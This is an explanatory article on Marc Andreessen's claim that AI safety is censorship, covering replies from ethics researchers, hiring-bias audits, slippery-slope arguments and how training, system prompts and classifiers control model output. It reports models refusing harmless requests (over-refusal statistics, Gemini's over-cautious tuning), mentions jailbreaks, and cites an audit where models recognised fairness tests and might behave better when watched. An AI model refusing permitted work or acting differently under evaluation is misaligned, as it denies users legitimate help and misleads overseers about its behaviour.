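# "AI safety is censorship": Marc Andreessen's claim and the reply from AI ethics researchers

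## What Andreessen claimed

"AI safety is censorship" sums up an argument that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made in June 2023 and pressed harder over the next eighteen months. He argues that people who try to stop AI systems from producing harmful output are repeating what happened to social media, and that rules aimed at first only at the worst material will expand until they suppress ordinary speech. Researchers in AI ethics and fairness, who study how AI systems now in use affect people, reply that these systems already cause documented harm, especially through biased decisions, and that this harm justifies regulation.

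In the essay that set off the dispute, Andreessen criticizes what he calls "AI alignment" and reserves the term "AI safety" for people who fear that AI will kill everyone. He does not write that AI safety is censorship, but the phrase roughly summarizes his argument, and he came closer to saying it in later interviews.

Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Netscape. He and Ben Horowitz run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* adds that he was an early investor in Facebook and a member of its board. So when he wrote about AI, he had a financial interest in its growth and had seen the disputes over online speech from inside a company central to them.

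### The essay of June 2023

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) sorted public worry about AI into five fears: that it will kill us all, ruin our society, take all our jobs, produce crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He rejected all but the last. a16z published the essay on its website on 6 June, a week after hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a public warning about extinction. Andreessen told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). Thompson broadly shares Andreessen's view of AI, but in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* he warned readers that they might not be satisfied with his efforts to make Andreessen flesh out some of the arguments.

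Andreessen makes the censorship argument in answer to the fear that AI will ruin society. He takes that fear to be about "harmful" outputs, and his summary of it mentions only hate speech and misinformation. But someone could fear that AI will damage society through the decisions it is used to make, such as who gets a loan, without worrying about what a chatbot says.

His argument then runs roughly as follows.

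1. Work on AI harms carries social media moderation over to AI. Governments and activists pressed the platforms for years to suppress content, and the same concerns are now moving to the new technology.
2. Algorithmic bias belongs with hate speech. Andreessen calls it hate speech's "mathematical counterpart".
3. Some restrictions are unavoidable. Every country outlaws some content, and nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence, so nobody can hold an absolutist position on free speech.
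4. Once a framework for restricting even terrible content exists, agencies and pressure groups demand ever more suppression, and the demands never stop. The slippery slope, he writes, "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability".
5. A narrow elite sets the rules. The people behind them come from a thin slice of coastal America, and most of the world does not share their ideology.
6. AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", so the fight over its output matters far more than the fight over social media did.

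From these he concludes that his readers should not let "the thought police" suppress AI.

Andreessen takes half a sentence, in brackets, to equate algorithmic bias with a sort of speech, and he gives no reason for it. Researchers use "algorithmic bias" to mean systematic errors or unequal results in automated systems, including systems that rank or score people and produce no text. If bias of this kind is a sort of speech, then measures against it are a sort of speech control, and the rest of his argument applies to them. Otherwise, his argument applies only to chatbots and image generators.

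Andreessen's concession that some limits are unavoidable is also hard to reconcile with his claim that restrictions inevitably grow. If both were true, restrictions would grow on every platform, including the ones he admires. But he allows for "certain exceptions" among social media services, with links to Twitter and Substack. If there are exceptions, the growth is a tendency, perhaps a strong one, rather than an inevitability, which raises the question of why some services resisted it. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, in margin notes on a printout of Andreessen's essay, objected with the Latin maxim *abusus non tollit usum*, which means that the abuse of a thing is no argument against its proper use. Otherwise, Jacobs added, we could have no laws at all.

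Andreessen offered evidence through the links around this passage, nearly all of which concern social media. Some lead to the Twitter Files, internal records of Twitter's moderation that Elon Musk gave to journalists after buying the company, and to a congressional subpoena letter about a State Department office that countered foreign propaganda. Others lead to the civil rights group Color of Change, the Stanford Internet Observatory, and two federal statutes that make it a crime to conspire against people's rights or to abuse official power to deprive them of those rights. One link concerns AI. It leads to a Stanford page on how propagandists might misuse language models, which describes research on a possible threat and gives no instance of anyone suppressing a model's output.

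Gordon (2023), in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, noted in Fortune the next day that Andreessen had cited no specific example of censorship going too far in AI. He could have cited OpenAI, which, as Gordon pointed out, was already blocking ChatGPT from answering prompts for hateful, violent or adult content, or Musk's complaint that companies trained AI "to be woke". Without such examples, the essay rests on an analogy between a pattern Andreessen saw in one industry and what he expected to happen in another. Such analogies can turn out right, but in June 2023 there was little evidence from AI to check this one against.

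Andreessen argues that because AI will be the "control layer" for everything, a lot is at stake if the wrong people write its rules. But the same premise makes having no rules more dangerous. If AI is going to run everything, an AI that misjudges patients or job applicants is a much bigger problem than an offensive post ever was.

### Who is doing the censoring

Andreessen presents the "trust and safety" wars as the precedent for AI. Trust and safety teams at technology companies write and enforce rules on content and conduct. Most of their work, such as dealing with spam, fraud, stalking and images of child abuse, has little to do with political opinion. Andreessen is referring to their decisions about contested claims on elections or vaccines.

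Whether any of this amounts to censorship depends partly on who does it. Censorship is the suppression of expression by an authority, which may be a state or a company, but American law treats the two very differently. The First Amendment restrains government but does not stop a private company from deleting a post or building a chatbot that declines to write one. Such choices may count as the company's protected speech. Cases are harder when officials informally pressure a company to remove or change speech, which lawyers call jawboning.

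Andreessen's language covers all of these at once. He writes that opponents of alignment work see it as a "fused government-corporate-academic authoritarian speech dictatorship". For social media, he does allege a mechanism, in which officials and activists press companies and the companies give way. But the AI limits that Gordon described in 2023 were rules that companies had set for their own products, partly to avoid embarrassment. Some years earlier, Microsoft's chatbot Tay had ended in embarrassment after it began to produce racist remarks. People may well object to a company's rules, especially if a few companies supply most of the world's AI, but that objection concerns market power and editorial judgment, and it needs different evidence from a charge of state censorship.

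### What "alignment" means

According to Andreessen, the vocabulary of AI risk had recently changed. People who feared that AI would kill everyone had used the term "AI safety", and people worried about social harms came to use "AI alignment". He adds that the original safety camp resents the shift and has half-jokingly proposed renaming its subject "AI notkilleveryoneism".

Researchers use the words differently. AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and it began mostly with the fear that such systems would escape human control. Alignment means making an AI system act on the intentions or values its makers choose, and people with that fear had been calling their central technical problem "alignment" for years before the essay. A foul-mouthed chatbot would be aligned in this sense if its makers wanted one. Even Andreessen's link next to the words "Human values"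 goes to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for warning of catastrophe from advanced AI, and so part of the camp that he says uses the other term.

His account has some basis. Companies use much the same training methods to make a model follow instructions and to make it refuse requests, so a technique invented for control can also enforce a content policy. Both alignment researchers and their critics have also asked the question he puts to the field, "Whose human values?"

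The problem is that Andreessen treats everyone who asks for limits as one movement. In a note beside this passage, Jacobs writes that it is "not at all clear" that the people worried about AI are the people who want speech codes. He offers Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long predicted that AI will destroy humanity, as someone who is hardly "woke". Many ethics researchers regard talk of extinction as a distraction from harm to people now. Andreessen knows about this disagreement, since he reports the safety camp's irritation himself. Yet earlier in the essay he puts the "AI safety expert", the "AI ethicist" and the "AI risk researcher" into a single profession whose members are "paid to be doomers". The two camps sometimes want the same law, but for different reasons, and evidence against the extinction fear is irrelevant to whether a hiring program discriminates.

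### What he would do instead

Later in the essay, Andreessen proposes remedies for the one fear he accepts, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He would rely first on criminal law. Hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank, making a bioweapon and committing a terrorist act are already crimes, and he says he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that isn't already illegal. If someone identifies one, "we ban that use". He would also use AI for defence. For example, he proposes countering fake people and fake videos with systems that let people verify themselves and genuine content with cryptographic signatures. He closes with a plan to let large companies and startups build AI as fast as they can, put no regulatory barriers in the way of open-source AI, and have governments work with the private sector on defences.

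Andreessen does not oppose all rules. He wants the law to punish crimes people commit with AI without restricting what AI may say. Every crime on his list is intentional, so the list is a poor guide to cases where a system treats people unfairly without anyone intending it. Whether existing law already covers those cases is a separate and partly empirical question.

It is also unclear why Andreessen's slippery-slope argument doesn't apply to his own remedy. A power to ban each newly discovered bad use looks like a framework for restriction, which pressure groups could try to widen. A defender might reply that legislatures ban specific conduct in public and courts review the result, whereas a company can rewrite a content policy overnight. That distinction seems reasonable, but it would also mean that the danger lies in unaccountable rules and that a narrow, public statute on AI could be acceptable.

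### From the manifesto to "censorship machines"

On 16 October 2023 a16z published a second, more sweeping text by Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Under the heading "The Enemy", he lists "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management", "sustainability" and "de-growth" as names for a six-decade demoralization campaign. He also names "speech control and thought control" as an enemy. He says the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, a softer line than in June, when he called the AI risk movement a cult.

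The manifesto makes explicit a moral charge that was only implicit before. Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that a prevented AI would have averted "a form of murder". On that view, caution about AI would be wrong even if it didn't restrict anyone's speech. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) traced the manifesto to claims in the June essay and faulted him for ignoring or belittling evidence of harm. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) answered his attack on "risk management" and "tech ethics" by pointing to the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where witnesses were then describing what happens when people ignore both for the sake of growth. The article acknowledged that Andreessen's firm had not backed FTX.

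In 2024 he narrowed the claim, explaining that companies may set rules for their own services and that he feared a few AI firms joined with government. This fits the June essay, whose closing plan warns against a government-protected cartel of AI companies. A note to *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, a podcast episode by Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), mentions growing conflicts over censorship within the AI safety community, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the community exists to censor.

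His other statements that year took the opposite view. In February, after Google's Gemini had produced racially anachronistic pictures of historical figures, he claimed the results were deliberate. He repeated the claim in December to Bari Weiss of The Free Press, a publication in which he and his wife were small early investors. UnHerd (2024) quoted him as saying that AI companies "were born as censorship machines". He said they had watched social media take a decade to become that and had decided to "do it up front". Large groups of employees write the policies and encode them in the systems, he said, so most of what users experience is intentional. He thought political control of AI was a thousand times more dangerous than political control of social media, "maybe a million times", because AI will run health care, education and government. He acknowledged that this "hasn't rolled all the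 way out yet".

This argument differs from the one Andreessen made in June 2023, in which reasonable limits came first and outside pressure then widened them. In the December version, the companies impose broad limits from the start, without outside pressure, because most of their staff agree with the policy. In another interview, quoted by Mind Matters, Andreessen recalls what he and Horowitz expected from Washington before a visit in May 2024. They expected the government "or adjuncts of the government" to control AI to keep out hate speech and misinformation, which to him means that AI must be "completely politically controlled". Internal company policies could support his December claim, but his claim about Washington needs evidence of orders or threats from officials.

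## The reply that AI harms are documented and mostly not about speech

### Who answered Andreessen

Few AI ethics researchers have answered the censorship argument directly, and the most direct answer predates the June essay. On 3 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Andreessen tweeted, "'AI regulation' = 'AI ethics' = 'AI safety' = 'AI censorship'". Two minutes later he added that censoring AI means censoring people. He had already made, almost word for word, the claim that the essay only implies.

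The Intercept (2022) published a reply from Steven Piantadosi, who studies language and computation at the University of California, Berkeley. Piantadosi had just asked ChatGPT for a program to decide whether a person should be tortured, and the code returned yes for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran. He said he did not think "censorship" applied to a computer program, and that there are plenty of programs nobody should want to write, such as ones that commit fraud or hold a computer to ransom. The first point is weak, because Andreessen's second tweet is about the people who use the tool, and someone whose word processor blocked certain sentences could reasonably feel censored. The second point is better, because much of what software does isn't expression, and hardly anyone thinks a law against ransomware restricts speech.

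The June 2023 essay drew replies mostly from journalists. Gideon Lichfield answered it in WIRED. In *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, published in Fortune, Meyer (2023) accused Andreessen of "straw-manning the heck out of every call for caution". Meyer contrasted him with Meredith Whittaker, a former Google AI researcher who runs the Signal Foundation. Like Andreessen, she connects the old fights over social media moderation with newer worries about bias and hate speech in AI. She therefore accepts part of the first step in his argument, but she draws a very different conclusion.

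Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023) responded to the list of enemies in Andreessen's October manifesto. The writer, who agrees with Andreessen 60 to 70% of the time, thought he had trust and safety backwards. In the writer's view, moderation helps prevent state censorship, because governments have less reason to take control of platforms that companies have made safer. That is a prediction, much like Andreessen's own, and the article supports it mainly with an analogy to nuclear power, where it blames early accidents for the heavy regulation that followed. A reader objected in a comment that American rules had begun to raise costs around 1970, years before the Three Mile Island accident.

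Two of the best-known ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna, went through the manifesto on a podcast in April 2024. Both work at DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded after losing her job as co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team. They spent most of the episode on Andreessen's views of growth, markets and colonization. When they reached the list of enemies near the end, Hanna said he had put existential risk, ESG (environmental and social standards for investors) and tech ethics "all in the same breath". Neither discussed the censorship argument. Gebru thought Andreessen was arguing with people who share his faith in all-powerful AI but fear it will kill everyone. "He's not even addressing us", she said. That may be true of much of the manifesto, but not of the tweet, which names AI ethics, or the essay, which mentions algorithmic bias.

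Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender had made their general case in August 2023 in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which doesn't mention Andreessen. They want regulators to concentrate on harms including wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care.

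The researchers do not defend "AI safety" as a whole. They regard talk of extinction as hype that misdirects regulators, and on KQED they described AI's boosters and its doomers as flip sides of the same coin. Gebru and Hanna opened their podcast by announcing, as an April Fool's joke, that they were "going all in on AI safety". In a paper presented by DAIR, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that companies trying to build human-level AI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Andreessen might agree with some of this, since he suspects that big AI companies want regulation to protect them from competitors.

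The meaning of "safety" is also disputed. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out that reserving the word for extinction implies that biased policing isn't a safety matter for the people it affects. They also find that the two camps support many of the same policies. Someone can accept everything Hanna and Bender say about present harms and still think they are wrong to dismiss future ones.

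### Decisions and speech

Hanna and Bender's list includes two kinds of harm. Defamation and deepfake pornography harm people through content, and rules against them do restrict expression, even if they are justified. Wrongful arrests and denials of medical care are harmful decisions, and preventing them need not restrict speech. For example, a hospital can correct a program that ranks patients unfairly without limiting what anyone can say. None of these researchers put the point to Andreessen in quite this form, but it is the best answer one can draw from their examples to his remark that algorithmic bias is the "mathematical counterpart" of hate speech.

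A reporter for The Intercept asked ChatGPT for code to identify air travelers who posed a security risk. The code gave a risk score of 3 to a fictional American, "John Smith", who had visited Syria and Iraq, and a 4 to "Ali Mohammad" because he was Syrian. The code itself is text, which someone studying prejudice might even want, but an airport could run it to decide whom to search. A law against that use would regulate a decision, while stopping ChatGPT from writing the code would be much closer to regulating speech.

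American employment practice uses the "four-fifths rule" to check for unequal selection rates. If one group's rate is less than 0.8 times another's, that is a warning sign of disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking procedure harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose an employer's software selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another. The ratio is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6, which is below the threshold. The software would have to select 40 applicants from the second group to reach 0.8.

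The ratio is only a rule of thumb. With ten applicants in each group, selecting five from one and three from the other gives the same 0.6, but chance could easily explain the difference. An employer can also defend a low ratio by showing that the procedure tests something the job requires. Still, the calculation uses only who applied and who was selected, not what anyone said or thought.

### The evidence on biased decisions

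*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, made the subject famous. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about up to 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products for a 2019 paper, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Publicity seems to have been enough to make the companies improve, which supports the case for audits but not necessarily for new laws.

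In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a more consequential problem in a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost and treated that cost as a measure of need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the program scored them as healthier, even though it did not use race as an input. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. This is a very clear case against Andreessen's equation of AI safety with censorship, because the program discriminated without producing any text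 and was repaired by changing what it predicted.

Harm from AI in policing usually involves both a program and a person who trusts it too much. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan. Face recognition software had listed him as one of several possible matches, and the victim then chose his photograph. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition matches, most of them of Black people. Eight is few compared with the number of searches police run, but nobody knows how many other cases went unreported.

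Researchers have tested language models most in hiring, where the findings have also changed most. They usually submit pairs of applications that are identical except for a name that suggests race or gender. In an American experiment from 2004, résumés with typically White names drew 50% more callbacks from human employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this kind of test on fourteen language models, each of which judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points, a little more than the 1.6 points in a recent experiment on large American firms. Of the thirteen later models, nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear preference. GPT-3.5 also favored men, while most later models favored women.

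Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found gaps in the same direction in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, models favored Black over White candidates and women over men, and interview rates differed by up to 12%. Models that seem neutral in a test without such details may behave differently in actual use.

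Other audits found bias in the opposite direction, or in both directions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that An and colleagues (2025) used more than 360,000 randomized résumés and found that leading models scored Black men lower and Black women higher. A comparison that pools men and women could miss this, because the two effects would partly cancel. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested eighteen models in a Singaporean setting, using anonymized résumés that still contained clues such as languages and hobbies. Men with Chinese or Caucasian associations did better than women with Malay or Indian ones, so deleting names may not help much.

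The most cautious recent result comes from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five current models in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference between groups that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When asked the purpose of an obvious test, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. A model that recognizes an audit might behave better during it, so the researchers disguised some tests by mixing stronger and weaker applications. They still found no clear racial effect, and being first on the list affected the results about as much as any demographic difference. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported for charitable aid, but their tests in lending and medicine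 were not sensitive enough to do so.

On this evidence, the claim that chatbots generally prefer White men is out of date. Bias depends on the model, the task and the wording, and can go in either direction. This complicates the ethics researchers' usual account of who gets hurt. It also gives Andreessen some support, because Gao and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the reversal came from the training that companies use to shape a model's behavior. But a White man whom a program rejects because of his name has the same complaint as anyone else rejected for that reason, and finding such cases requires the same audits.

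These tests use invented applicants, so they don't show how many real people have lost jobs. Swapping names also shows only whether the name changes a model's output. The health care program would have passed such a test because it didn't use race as an input, yet it had a large disparate impact. Keeping a human in charge may not prevent biased hiring. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés alongside a simulated AI with racial preferences and followed its advice up to 90% of the time.

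### Misinformation is different

Misinformation is speech, so the reply about decisions doesn't apply to it. Anyone who wants to restrict misinformation has to show that it does enough damage to justify the restriction, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI were overblown. AI makes false stories easier to produce, but there were already far more of them than anyone reads, and their spread depends mostly on demand. Better fakes add little when crude ones already satisfy the people who want them. They also doubted that messages tailored to individuals would be much more persuasive.

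The 2024 elections gave some support to this view. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes from that year and found that half were not meant to deceive. Some campaigns, for example, used AI to translate or voice their own messages. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made content like the deceptive half without AI at modest cost. But a database of known fakes misses any that nobody noticed, and it leaves out private conversations with chatbots.

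Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied those conversations in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in Science. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The models persuaded people mostly by including a lot of information in their answers, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

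That is better evidence of a danger than anything available in 2023. Simon and colleagues also didn't need to consider that a conversation doesn't have to compete for attention in a crowded feed. But the participants had agreed to take part, and campaigns may struggle to get voters to spend several minutes arguing with a bot. A state that responded by deciding which political claims a chatbot may make would be doing what Andreessen fears. Requiring a company to disclose that it had trained a bot to persuade would be a much smaller step, though still a rule about speech.

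### Values, and words that decide things

A defender of Andreessen could agree that biased decisions are not speech but object that "bias" has no neutral definition. This objection has a mathematical basis. In 2016 and 2017, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that some reasonable measures of fairness cannot all be met at once when the predicted event is more common in one group than in another, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

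Suppose a program predicts who will commit another crime. There are 100 people in each of two groups, and 50 in the first and 30 in the second will reoffend. The program flags 70% of the future reoffenders in each group, which is 35 people in the first and 21 in the second. In each group, 70% of the people it flags will reoffend, so it must flag 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second. It therefore wrongly flags 15 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend, or 30%, and 9 of the 70 in the second, or 13%. A flag is equally reliable for both groups, but a person who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

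Data can't settle which kind of equality matters more. Someone has to choose, so it is fair for Andreessen to ask whose values should count, and there is reason to be suspicious of experts who present one measure as simply correct. But leaving the program alone is also a choice, usually one its maker has already made without telling anyone. A rule about bail or hiring doesn't become a rule about speech because it involves this choice.

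Chatbots are a harder case because their answers are both a product and something like speech. A model that reads a résumé and answers "no" has made a decision about a person, but when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts, the harm lay in the words themselves. Companies use much the same training to shape both kinds of answer, so a model trained hard against prejudice in hiring may also give evasive answers to ordinary questions about race. This lends some support to Andreessen's worry, because a duty to prevent discrimination could change what a general-purpose chatbot will discuss.

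The risk depends on where the correction happens. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps in their hiring tests to below 2.5% by suppressing the model's internal signals for race and gender while it assessed candidates. An employer with access to a model's internals could do this in its screening tool without changing the model for anyone else.

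## Whether limits on AI output grow into censorship

Andreessen predicts that limits on AI will spread beyond one employer's hiring tool. He calls their growth "an inevitability" and cites a decade of social media as proof.

### What makes a slope slippery

A slippery slope argument can be about logic or about causes. The logical version holds that anyone who lets a company block bomb recipes must, to be consistent, let it block political jokes. That is plainly wrong, since anyone can state the difference between the two. Andreessen's version is causal. He expects agencies and pressure groups to demand more once they have a rule to build on, which they can do without being consistent.

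Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, took the causal version of the slippery slope argument seriously in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defined a slippery slope as any situation where decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Being able to draw a clear line between A and B doesn't help if later voters, judges and officials won't keep to it.

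Volokh described many ways one policy can lead to another, and at least three of them could apply to AI. The simplest is that the first policy makes the second cheaper. A government would have to search every home to confiscate unregistered guns, but registration gives it a list of owners' addresses. Similarly, a company that has built a filter for bomb recipes can adapt it to another subject for much less than the original cost.

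A rule can also change attitudes. Volokh explained in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a post on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that people often infer from a rule's existence that the reasons behind it are probably sound. They may then accept other rules that rest on the same reasons. If a chatbot declines to write slurs because offensive words are harmful, its users may also accept its refusal to discuss offensive opinions.

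Limits can also grow because people want them enforced. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) uses the example of marijuana. Some people would rather keep it legal, but once a ban exists they dislike seeing others flout it, so they support harsher enforcement than they would have chosen at the start. AI companies face something similar with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Each successful jailbreak embarrasses the company, and the easy response is a broader filter that also blocks more harmless requests.

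Volokh partly supports Andreessen. He thinks it can be rational to start out opposed to a small proposal when its backers also want a much bigger one, which is roughly how Andreessen treats trust and safety activists. But Volokh also writes that none of the processes by which one decision leads to another works "automatically or deterministically". The first decision can even make the second less likely, for instance by rousing people who oppose both. He wanted to include historical case studies but mostly gave up, because it is so hard to tell whether the first decision caused the second or the second would have happened anyway. It is also hard to tell in Andreessen's example of a decade of social media. Platforms may have tightened their rules because earlier rules invited more demands, or because elections and a pandemic gave people new things to worry about.

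### Three places to restrict a model

The best argument that AI makes B easier comes from the field Andreessen attacks. Ball and Hackemann (2026), writing as alignment researchers, presented *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They describe three stages at which a developer can control what a language model produces.

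Before training, the developer filters the text the model will learn from, using lists of forbidden words and websites or a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. This is expensive because any major change to the filter means training the model again from scratch. It also has the deepest effect, because the model can't repeat a fact that was missing from its training text unless someone supplies it later.

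After this first round of training, the developer teaches the model how to behave. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Some companies replace much of the human rating with written principles, which the model uses to criticize and revise its own answers. Rewriting a principle is easier than collecting thousands of new ratings. The effects of this training last, although clever prompts can get around them and further training can remove them.

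Once the model is in use, its operator can add a system prompt, which is a set of hidden instructions placed before the user's text. The operator can also run classifiers that check questions and answers and block any they flag. Both methods are inexpensive and take effect immediately, but neither changes what the model knows.

These methods work the same way whatever the operator wants to suppress. A set of prompts that a model must refuse, for example, can cover nerve gas or a massacre by the army. Ball and Hackemann therefore call alignment a dual-use technology, like nuclear physics.

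### China and Grok

China's August 2023 rules require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. According to Ball and Hackemann, the internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese companies also filter their training data. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because an output filter had caught it.

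Some of China's state censorship also affects users in other countries. Western models have shown signs of self-censorship when prompted in simplified Chinese, because the state had already censored the Chinese text they were trained on. This can happen even if their developers didn't intend it.

It can be hard to tell a safety refusal from a political one. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate them with 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. They replaced each prompt with a bland question about whether the model could answer questions on the topic, and counted a refusal of the bland version as censorship. Most of the seven models they tested, all now old, showed some censorship by this measure. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused a question that was sensitive in China but answered one that was sensitive in France.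 The method can't show why a model refuses, though, and a badly tuned safety filter might also block a bland question about terrorism.

China clearly shows that these tools can be used to censor, but it is weak evidence that limits on AI output grow into censorship. The Chinese state censored newspapers and search engines long before chatbots existed, and it didn't build its list of forbidden subjects by first banning bomb recipes and then giving in to activists. Western safety research may have made that censorship easier and more precise, but it didn't create the wish to censor.

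A single owner controlled Grok. In 2025 Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked, and the model's tone soon changed. Ball and Hackemann also cite Grok's promotion of claims of a white genocide in South Africa, which they treat as deliberate, though xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. In July, after new instructions encouraged it to be more "politically incorrect", Grok praised Hitler and produced other antisemitic posts. Nobody seems to have wanted that result, but a few lines of hidden text had changed a widely used chatbot's answers about politics, and neither a government nor a trust and safety team had asked for the change.

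Ball and Hackemann still think alignment research should continue. They mention suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, the help unguarded models could give terrorists, and the greater damage a misaligned system could do as it acts with less supervision. They would prefer that companies disclose how they align their models and that independent tests check for suppressed information. Like Andreessen, they also want competition, with enough models that users can leave a bad one.

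Some libertarians would stop alignment work altogether. They argue that Microsoft doesn't inspect every Word document for radical pamphlets, so it is unclear why a chatbot should protect adults from what they ask for. They also see jailbreaks as a useful safeguard for freedom. The comparison with Word works well for pamphlets, but less well for chemistry, because a chatbot can fill in steps its user doesn't know and Word can't.

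Other critics think the danger is exaggerated. They argue that a government that wants to censor can ban foreign models, as China has, and that courts in democracies protect free speech. Ball and Hackemann reply that this protection depends on states being willing and able to enforce it, and that American law may even protect a private company that manipulates its own model.

### The best evidence for Andreessen

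In February 2024, some people who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 got images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range made no sense. The system had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Andreessen's claim that the results were deliberate is therefore half right. Google tuned the system deliberately, and the tuning distorted history in a product meant for the general public, but the company had no reason to want those images. The episode fits his later account, in which companies impose their values from the start, better than it fits the idea that limits gradually grow into censorship.

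Over-refusal, or declining harmless requests, is easier to measure. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters, refused 2.3%, 2.7% and 4.3% of 100,000 English prompts from real chatbot conversations. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals is probably lower.

Specialists can be refused much more often. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested many models on identical biology research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts designed to be harmless, and GPT-5.5 refused those more often than borderline ones (57.9% against 51.9%). A biologist could reasonably call that absurd. But the results don't fit the claim that coastal American ideology explains the refusals. The model that refused most, Kimi K2.6, is Chinese, and so is DeepSeek V3.2,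 which tied with models from Amazon and Meta for the fewest refusals. Unnecessary refusals can also fall. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made fewer of them than GPT-5.6 Sol and handled unsafe requests better.

Andreessen's argument is stronger on political slant. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers to questions on 20 disputed issues, without telling them which model had written each answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT's default answers received an average rating of 0.72 from people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 from people on the conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Llama showed smaller gaps in the same direction, and Grok scored about equally with both sides, at 0.61 and 0.60.

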